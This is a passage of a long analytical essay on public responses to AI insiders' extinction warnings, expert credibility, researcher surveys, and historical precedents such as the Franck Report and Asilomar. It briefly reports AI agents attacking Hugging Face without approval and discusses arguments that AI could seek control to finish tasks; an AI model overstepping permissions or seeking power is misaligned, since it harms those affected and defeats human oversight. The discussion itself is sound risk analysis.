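Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to them. Sharma resigned in February 2026, just as polls first showed majority opposition. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby.

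Trippenbach and colleagues think that many people see AI as one part of an economy that already treats them badly. Such people might be glad to share a post in which an insider criticises the industry, even though anger about an electricity bill gives them no particular reason to believe in human extinction. This explanation fits Coxon well but Sharma badly, because if hostility to data centres were the main influence, Sharma should have reached more people than Leike, unless his vague letter or the short counting period held him back.

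Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran. In this self-reinforcing process, people find a claim, true or false, more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Some people join because they take the repetition as evidence, and others because they don't want to be the only one who disagrees.

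A related idea is the information cascade, in which many people can agree on the basis of very little evidence. Suppose that "dangerous" and "safe" are equally likely, and that each person has a private hint that is right two times out of three. The first two people both say "dangerous". The third person's hint is "safe", but two hints outweigh one, so she also says "dangerous". She would have said the same if her hint had been "dangerous", so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer and reasons in the same way. The first two hints are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the crowd has an 80% chance of being right, no matter how many more people join it.

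In a cascade, luck can also make a large difference to how popular something becomes. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited about 14,000 people to download songs by unknown bands. They split many of these people among eight separate copies of a website, each of which showed what its earlier visitors had chosen. Different songs became hits in different copies, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Similarly, Coxon's post may have needed to be clear and alarming to have a chance of spreading widely, and then needed some luck to reach 100 million views instead of 5 million.

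Three posts are not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed. The incidents and the hostility to data centres probably made the audience more receptive, the colleagues made the story more credible, and repetition made it more popular. This is a guess, and a cascade is especially easy to propose afterwards because almost anything that becomes popular can look like one.

The comparison weakens the prediction that rank brings attention. Coxon reached far more people than Leike and Sharma combined, though each of them ran a team and he did not. But Howard Becker and Stuart Hall were describing institutions in which high-ranking people or reporters decide who gets heard. On social media, an unknown employee can reach the public before any editor has considered his rank.

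Rank may have mattered at the next stage. Coxon's supporters included Hubinger and Marks, who lead teams at Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio. People with less standing often need someone more prominent to vouch for them, as the radiologists who found signs of child abuse needed a prominent paediatrician. The figures include no pioneer, so they cannot show whether Hinton would have drawn a larger audience than Coxon with the same words in the same week.

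### From attention to political action

A post can get 100 million views without changing many people's minds. In the 2023 YouGov poll, about three in four Democrats and Republicans already thought that AI could eventually threaten human existence. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. They also found that people ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Coxon may therefore have reminded people of a fear they already had. Finding out whether he also strengthened it would require polls that asked the same question just before and just after his post.

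Politicians reacted quickly. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg argues that no earlier warning had produced such an immediate response from both parties.

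Lichtenberg explains this with the Overton window, the range of opinions that politicians can safely express at a given time. He thinks that extinction from AI used to be mostly outside this window and is now inside it.

In 2023, the Senate heard from both Altman and Bengio, and the British summit on AI safety led to Bengio's report for governments. These responses took longer and required much more work than a senator's remark. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, since ChatGPT alone had given politicians a reason to take an interest.

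The reactions to Coxon are also weaker evidence of political change than they appear. Sanders seems to have been working on his legislation already, so Coxon gave him a useful witness more than a new opinion. Yassamin Ansari cited engineers' warnings when she asked Congress to regulate, but a critic of the industry might want regulation anyway. Cruz's reaction is more informative because he has argued for light regulation of AI, but calling a risk scary doesn't commit him to voting for any limits.

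A better test is whether legislators who used to oppose binding rules start to sponsor or vote for them, and keep doing so after news coverage fades. Even then, it would be hard to separate the insiders' influence from that of the incidents, unless the legislators cited evidence that only insiders could have supplied.

Opponents of data centres had achieved more by that standard before Coxon wrote anything. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Lichtenberg. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction. It is easier to stop a building than to regulate a technology, and higher electricity bills affect voters now.

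## Does knowing how to build AI make someone an authority on catastrophe?

Surveys and experiments can show whom people believe, but they cannot show whether people are right to believe them. Someone who thinks that the public should listen to AI insiders usually relies on an argument like this:

1. The speaker is an expert on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The speaker is sincere.
3. Other experts broadly agree.
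4. The warning therefore deserves weight.

Even a sincere speaker may know too little about the question, or hold an opinion that most equally qualified people reject.

### How a non-expert can judge an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone who knows little about a subject can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions.

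Knowing more than the public is not enough to make someone an expert, because in a subject full of mistakes a person could avoid a few and still know very little. Geoffrey Hinton surely knows more about the dangers of AI than most people, but it is possible that nobody yet knows enough to count as an expert on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use:

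- the experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- their credentials and their reputation among other experts
- their interests and biases
- their record of being right in the past

Non-experts usually can't check a technical argument. They can notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves some unanswered, but the first may just be a more practised debater. Credentials are easy to look up, and few researchers have stronger ones than Hinton, but credentials show only that other experts approved of the work they examined.

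Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Only astronomers can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day next century, but anyone in the city that day can check the prediction. Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction this way in time for the answer to be useful. But AI insiders also make smaller predictions that can be checked, and their record on these gives some idea of what they understand well.

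### What a machine-learning scientist knows

A warning of AI catastrophe combines claims about how AI systems work, how fast they will improve and how societies will respond.

Scientists who build AI know the most about how the systems work, but even they often cannot explain why a network gave a particular answer.

Scientists know less about how fast AI will improve. They see promising experiments before the public does, but progress also depends on investment, the supply of chips and electricity, and discoveries nobody has made yet.

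People who build AI have no special training in how societies will respond to it. A catastrophe may depend on whether companies let AI systems run important services unsupervised, whether the police catch someone who is trying to build a weapon, and whether governments cooperate. Yoshua Bengio wrote that judging the risk takes expertise in several fields besides AI. Sandman (2017), a specialist in risk communication, writes that technical experts "deserve no special credibility on values and policy questions". How much risk is worth accepting in return for better medicine, for example, is partly a question of values.

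These gaps make a scientist's estimate of the danger less reliable, but they don't mean the estimate is too high. A computer scientist who misjudges governments could be too optimistic about them as easily as too pessimistic.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to Inside Story, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of AI he had pioneered, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

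The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists and still has too few, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

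The forecast failed even though the technology advanced. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one kind of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. In a passage that Gans quotes, Mousa adds that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach.

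Law and money mattered as well. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. AI has also made scans cheaper and faster, which helped increase demand. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI could learn to read scans from his advice that medical schools stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis. That is a reasonable reading of his prediction, but it does not justify his advice.

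Even the narrower prediction was probably too confident. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared radiologists with five leading AI models, including GPT-5, on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists did better on every type of scan. These were general-purpose models from 2025, so newer or more specialised ones might do better, and AI may already match radiologists on routine cases. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, has said AI could replace a great many radiologists now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. Katz has budgets to meet and AuntMinnie is a radiology news site, so neither is neutral.

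Hinton's mistake may have done some harm. A young physician wrote in The New Republic that he knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like his. A false alarm from a famous scientist can do harm, especially if it persuades people to leave work that still needs doing.

Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading medical images, but he was too confident about how soon and wrong about what hospitals would do. Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on how institutions behave, so his record is a reason to treat his with caution. But hospitals could adopt the new models slowly because nobody could use them there without the hospitals' permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without waiting for anyone's approval. Slow institutions protected radiologists' jobs, but that slowness might be a disadvantage against software that acts without permission.

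One failed forecast is also too little to judge Hinton's track record by. He was right about neural networks, which he backed for a long time while they were unpopular, and that judgment was at least as important as the forecast.

### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the opposite mistake. In late 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best score any AI would get on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published its results, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

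The set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast for 2026 was wrong by about three. But the institute had found the same kind of error in an earlier study of three other tests, so this one was probably not a fluke.

The panel included economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the result does not show how well the people who build AI would have done alone. Knowing the subject may have helped. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting world events. When the two groups disagreed, the panel's experts usually expected more progress, and on this test that was closer to what happened.

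Anyone who cites the prediction about radiologists as proof that AI experts exaggerate should also explain why many experts have been too cautious. Experts may underestimate how quickly AI improves on tests and overestimate how quickly better scores change the wider world. A few examples cannot establish this, but it would fit the idea that scientists know the systems better than they know the institutions that use them.

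### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate. He found that the people who produced the knowledge about a missile were fairly uncertain about its accuracy, because they knew the weaknesses of their own tests. People one step removed, such as officials who had committed themselves to the missile and relied on the engineers' figures, were much more certain. People further away, or who preferred a different weapon, were also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

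If AI fits this pattern, the public should expect more doubt from the researchers who build it than from investors and politicians. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite MacKenzie and say that their survey of AI researchers supports his idea. But their results mainly show that researchers hold many different opinions, and researchers can disagree with one another while each is certain of their own view. The survey also did not measure how close each respondent was to the most advanced systems. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, while companies build most of those systems.

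Individual insiders do not fit the pattern neatly either. Inside Story suggests that nobody may be more confident that AI will eliminate jobs than the engineers building it. Hinton's certainty about radiology in 2016 looks like an example. But he was very close to deep learning and at least one step removed from radiology, so MacKenzie might have placed him at the bottom of the trough on that question. Hinton has not claimed the same certainty about whether AI will end in catastrophe.

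Another, more basic difference is that MacKenzie's engineers had a missile they could test, while a forecast of catastrophe is usually about AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody has first-hand knowledge of them. A confident tone from an AI insider is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right. It may even be a sign that the speaker is talking about a subject whose difficulties they know less well.

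### Yann LeCun's dissent

LeCun's standing as a scientist is similar to Hinton's and Bengio's. Yet he believes the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The same paper cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

LeCun has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he wrote that people want to dominate each other because of how they evolved, and that engineers don't need to build the same drive into machines. In 2023 he compared worrying about superhuman AI with asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets very reliable as they developed them.

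Hinton would reply to the point about evolution that a machine could seek power without desiring it, if it worked out that more control would help it finish a task. The turbojet comparison depends on the early failures of superhuman AI being small enough to learn from, as crashes of early jets were. Hinton and LeCun both understand neural networks extremely well, so their disagreement is probably about how future machines would behave and how well people would manage them.

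*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses LeCun alongside two other prominent sceptics, Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell has called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that it draws attention away from more important problems. Her view that catastrophe is unlikely contradicts Hinton's, but her complaint about attention could be fair even if he is right about the danger.

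Swoboda and colleagues observe that critics usually make these arguments in interviews and opinion pieces, and seldom in scholarly papers. A scientist who thinks a question is silly is unlikely to spend a year writing a paper about it, so a reader who follows Goldman's advice to see who answers whom cannot safely conclude from the shortage of papers that the sceptics have lost. But the shortage does mean that other scholars have had fewer chances to test the sceptics' arguments.

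### When agreement adds evidence

Famous scientists are on both sides, and Goldman warns against carelessly counting how many support each. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

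We can put this in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, X the event that Hinton accepts it, and Y the event that Bengio does. The strength of their combined evidence is:

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hinton would accept the claim with probability 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false. His acceptance then doubles the odds, so an outsider who began at 20% would move to about 33%. If Bengio copied Hinton, the last bracket would equal 1 and the outsider would stay at 33%. If Bengio were just as reliable and independent, his agreement would double the odds again and the outsider would reach 50%. If he were partly independent, agreeing with Hinton 90% of the time when the claim was true and 60%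 when it was false, the outsider would reach about 43%.

Bengio's new forecast seems to be partly independent of Hinton's. He based it partly on his own research, but he also found one of Hinton's main arguments persuasive, and both men changed their minds after seeing the same chatbots. If one of them misjudged ChatGPT, the other could easily have made the same mistake.

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some had surely thought about the risk for years, while others may have signed because they trusted Hinton and Bengio. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people had judged the risk for themselves. Counting sceptics has the same problem, because they influence each other too.

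The philosopher David Coady replied to Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006) that an opinion can add evidence even when it is not independent. This could happen, for example, if followers choose their leader well. An experienced researcher who defers to Hinton says nothing new about AI, but her choice suggests that someone who can judge his work considers him reliable. This helps an outsider who doesn't know whom to trust, though less so when the expert is already as famous as Hinton.

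### What surveys of AI researchers asked

The three surveys below seem to disagree, mainly because they asked different questions.

| Survey | When | Responses | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | How likely is an outcome as bad as human extinction? | 38% to 51% of researchers said at least 10%, depending on the wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, University College London | June and July 2024 | 4,260 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
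| Field | Published in 2025 | 111 | Do you agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI? | 43% agreed |

AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026, so its 2023 figures show what researchers thought before the most recent systems existed.

The same person could honestly give answers that seem to support opposite sides. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and be certain that criminals will use it for fraud this year. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, she would say 10%. If O'Donovan asked what worries her most, she might well say fraud, because it is already happening and she can imagine stopping it. If every researcher answered this way, O'Donovan would find that none of them named extinction, even though AI Impacts would find that they all took it seriously.

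Asking people about their greatest worry shows how they rank their concerns, but not how large each concern is. O'Donovan and colleagues treat their result as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. The result is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it cannot show that they consider extinction impossible or the risk negligible.

Their categories also make the figure for existential risk slightly smaller than it might have been. They counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, at 4.0%, although some of those respondents may have had a catastrophe in mind. A fear that terrorists would use AI to make a biological weapon would probably have been counted under malicious use, the most common worry at 10.6%. Even so, alignment, control and existential risk add up to at most 7.4%, so sorting the answers differently would not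 show that most respondents feared a catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which has a particular interest in existential risk, treated the researchers it surveyed as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The survey's results partly support this objection. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to perform every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the corresponding date for the second was 2116. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction means little.

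Some respondents may also have written a number like 5% to mean "unlikely". But many seem to have considered both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Whether experts "broadly agree" therefore depends on the claim. Many AI researchers agree with Hinton that a catastrophe is likely enough to mention, but few share Coxon's sense that it is the most urgent problem in AI. Neither Coxon's view nor LeCun's estimate that the risk is practically zero represents the field.

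### Do researchers worry less because they know less?

Field's survey suggests one explanation for the disagreement. He asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from research on AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory behind Hinton's worry that AI systems would seek control whatever their goals. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.)

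The people who knew least about AI safety research also worried least. Among those who knew of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

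If he is right, knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its dangers, much as designing software does not make someone an expert on computer security. The views of a machine-learning professor who had never studied safety would then deserve less weight than a safety researcher's, whether the professor was sceptical or worried.

Self-selection would explain the same numbers equally well. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who find the basic argument unconvincing will probably stop before they learn the vocabulary. People who have studied theology are more likely than average to believe in God, but this is weak evidence that God exists, because believers are more likely to study theology in the first place. People in a field that mostly attracts the worried may also miss weaknesses in the reasons for worry. Goldman considers biases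 shared by a whole field especially hard for outsiders to detect.

Field's results offer a small test of the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four short texts. Some presented arguments about the dangers of advanced technology, while one was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, a good explanation of the danger should have made some difference. But one short text teaches far less than years of study, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

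The link between knowledge and worry was also weak. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Around one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's research. The safety workers were much more worried than the others and knew the safety vocabulary better, so they may have produced much of the correlation.

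Field emailed 1,090 people and only about one in ten replied. People interested in AI safety were probably more willing to answer, in which case people in AI generally know and worry even less about it than his respondents do. The larger surveys also have low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues heard from fewer than one in twelve of the people they invited.

### What a worried minority can justify

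In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that a warning can deserve attention even if most experts disagree with it. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price used to direct a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, so he has some stake in the subject, but his rule is common in other fields. Emergency doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

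Price concludes that people who want governments to investigate the danger have to show only that it is credible, while people who want to dismiss it have to show that it is extremely unlikely. He accepts that both sides include major figures. He criticizes those who simply dismiss the danger, such as the editors of the journal *Nature*, who in 2023 called talk of extinction "fearmongering".

This argument requires little trust in experts. Suppose an outsider thinks there is only one chance in 100 that Hinton's estimate is reliable, and would otherwise put the risk at zero. If Hinton puts the risk at 10%, the outsider should put it at 0.1%. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight million expected deaths. Few people would refuse to look into a danger of that size. Price suggests an even lower threshold for concern. He estimates that about one passenger flight in 10 million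 has a serious accident, and thinks anything that threatens the whole species should be safer than that.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would let anyone demand anything by predicting a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who has no weapon but threatens enormous harm to anyone who keeps their wallet. If tiny probabilities counted, the victim would have to hand it over. Price replies that serious estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. They are, but they come from the same experts whose knowledge of the question is in doubt. His reply works only if their training and evidence make them more reliable than the thief. That is a very modest assumption about people who understand how AI systems work and can explain their reasoning.

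The argument justifies less than some of its supporters want. It gives governments a good reason to pay for research, test AI systems and prepare for failures, but it does not show that a catastrophe is probable or that any particular law would prevent one. A pause in AI development could delay useful medicines or help the companies that are already ahead, and someone has to weigh those drawbacks. If a remedy could go disastrously wrong, the low bar applies to the remedy too. Governments also can't use Price's rule to decide how to divide their money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because all three clear the bar.

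An investigation would also make the standing of whoever gave the warning matter less. Chest pain is reason enough to go to hospital, but surgeons decide whether to operate based on test results.

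## Earlier scientists and engineers who warned about their own work

Alvin Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence that someone is an expert. AI insiders have only a short record of forecasts, but earlier scientists and engineers also warned about technologies they helped to build, and we know what happened next. If such warnings were usually right, that would be a reason to take AI insiders' warnings more seriously.

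This section includes only cases in which the speaker helped build the technology and publicly warned that it could do large-scale harm. The rule has to come first because choosing cases after seeing how they ended would make it easy to prove almost anything. The rule excludes Rachel Carson, for example, who warned about pesticides but never made any.

Some of the best-known cases do not clearly count as public warnings by people about their own work. The atomic scientists of 1945 wrote in secret, and the public learned of their warning only after the war. Bill Joy had designed software and computers, but he warned mainly about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines. A strict definition could exclude both cases, leaving only the biologists of 1974 and the nuclear engineers of 1976.

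### The atomic scientists of 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, wrote a secret report for the government. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired the group. Its members included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, who had helped to discover plutonium.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already understood the physics. The country could not control the world's uranium supply either, since the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had some. A bigger stockpile would not help much, because an enemy who struck first could destroy American industry in a single attack. They concluded that protection depended on international agreement, and that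 a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust the United States. They therefore suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

They expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected it to take as long as 20 years. The scientists' first estimate was close partly by luck, because spies had sped up the Soviet work. Their second estimate was too short, as the Soviet arsenal was still far smaller than the American one ten years after Hiroshima.

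The Chicago scientists badly underestimated how powerful the bomb would be. They thought that in ten years one bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later was already about that powerful. By 1954 the United States had tested one roughly 750 times as powerful. The Chicago scientists had produced the bomb's materials but had not designed it, so even they had only part of the inside knowledge.

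Franck and colleagues wrote that they claimed no authority on national or international policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a danger unknown to the rest of the world. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), their recommendations did not persuade the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, or his advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who knew much more about the bomb than most of the people in Chicago.

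On 17 July, the day after the first test of the bomb, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). They warned that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, American cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The petition probably never reached Truman.

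The FBI was already following Szilard. Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser for help countering Szilard and his colleagues. After the war, someone compiled lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials used these lists to punish the signers.

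The government released the Franck Report in early 1946 but blacked out some passages, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). The scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, but a military censor changed "million" to "thousand".

### The biologists who paused their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped the plan after colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. He told Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" to learn two years later that other scientists were planning much the same experiment.

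In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in Science asking researchers to postpone the recombinant DNA experiments that most worried the group. These involved animal tumour viruses, or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The 11 signatories included James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed one of the field's main techniques. The group warned that recombinant molecules might be hazardous, but did not claim that a disaster was likely.

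Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. For some experiments they required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

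Some of the signatories soon came to doubt the warning. Watson decided that it had been a mistake, and Cohen argued in 1977 that nobody had produced evidence of the feared hazards. By then Boyer, another signatory, had gained a commercial interest in the new methods by co-founding Genentech, which used them to make drugs.

Later evidence also weakened the original fear. In 1979 researchers reported that they had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The American government relaxed its rules, and biologists have since done a great many recombinant DNA experiments without causing any known epidemic. The scientists who gave the warning lost little beyond some delayed research, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

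### Three engineers leave General Electric

Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from the nuclear division of General Electric (GE) on 2 February 1976. Minor (1976) wrote to his manager that nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons endangered "the future of all life on this planet", and that he hoped others in the industry who shared his concerns would stop and think.

Bridenbaugh's main technical complaint was much narrower and concerned the Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if a reactor loses its cooling water. Steam from a broken pipe would rush into a large pool and condense, lowering the pressure so that GE could build a smaller containment. But the designers had not allowed for the force of the rushing steam. Bridenbaugh said this force could "tear the containment apart", according to ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design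 Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011).

The engineers testified to Congress later that month. The Michigan Daily's *Scientists slam nuclear plants* (1976), a Reuter report, describes the committee as polite but at times sceptical. John Pastore, its chairman, told the engineers they had known from the start that radiation kills people, and asked whether a nuclear accident had ever killed anyone. Bridenbaugh replied that they were concerned about flaws in the system and what could happen in future.

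According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, nobody doubted that the three were sincere, but the magazine questioned their timing. They had decided in December to leave, then planned the announcement with the head of a group campaigning for limits on new reactors in a June referendum. All three also belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. GE replied that hundreds of people in the industry believed reactors could be safe.

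The government's advisory committee on reactor safety reviewed the complaints of the three men and of a fourth engineer. Moeller (1976) explained in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that most of the issues were not new to the committee and that the public could have confidence in the regulator's reviews. The committee's familiarity with the issues meant that the engineers had not invented them, though critics could take it as proof that they had little to add. Stephen Hanauer, a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, had suggested in 1972 that the government ban this type of containment. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Reactors at heart of Japanese nuclear crisis raised concerns*, a colleague privately called the idea "attractive" in some ways, but the agency did not act on it.

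Moeller listed six issues that were new to the committee. One was that operators' training simulators needed updating, though the regulator's staff had already decided this was not a problem. Another was whether to standardise control rooms to reduce human error. Three years later, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread what was happening, and about half of a reactor's core melted. A presidential commission criticised both their training and the control room. But GE had not built that reactor, and the accident caused no large-scale harm to public health.

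In 2011 three Mark I reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan after an earthquake and tsunami. Bridenbaugh did not claim this as a vindication of the engineers, though it looks like one. He told a reporter, in a story carried by Today, that as far as he knew the plant had corrected the flaws he identified, at "a fairly significant expense". He blamed the natural disaster, and added that the Mark I was "less forgiving" than some other designs. Donnelly-Smith reports in *Fukushima Factors* that a panel of Japanese and American experts also blamed the tsunami for the critical damage to the cooling systems.

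The three engineers gave up well-paid jobs, although they later made a living advising state governments on nuclear safety. Their resignation did not win the referendum, which Californians rejected by about two to one. American utilities did stop ordering reactors, but Walker's history *Three Mile Island* attributes the slump largely to rising costs and weak demand for electricity. By late 1975, before the three resigned from GE, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 projects.

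### Bill Joy and two earlier critics of computing

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired in April 2000 (Joy, 2000). The essay was about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). Joy wrote that his unease began with a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He expected computers to match the power of a human brain in about 30 years, and feared that his own work might help build something that replaced people.

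Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products, such as an engineered virus, might copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also be able to use the technologies without rare materials or large factories. He therefore proposed that scientists give up some lines of research.

Karin (2000), who ran a partnership of American supercomputing centres, wrote that Joy's essay was "getting a lot of buzz". But few scientists accepted his remedy. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had ignored how societies respond to new technologies. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that the self-copying molecular machines Joy feared were physically impossible.

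Joy's fear about viruses soon looked more realistic. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. No such virus has caused a catastrophe, and it is too early to judge his forecast about intelligent machines. Joy stayed at Sun for three years after his warning, so it apparently did him little harm.

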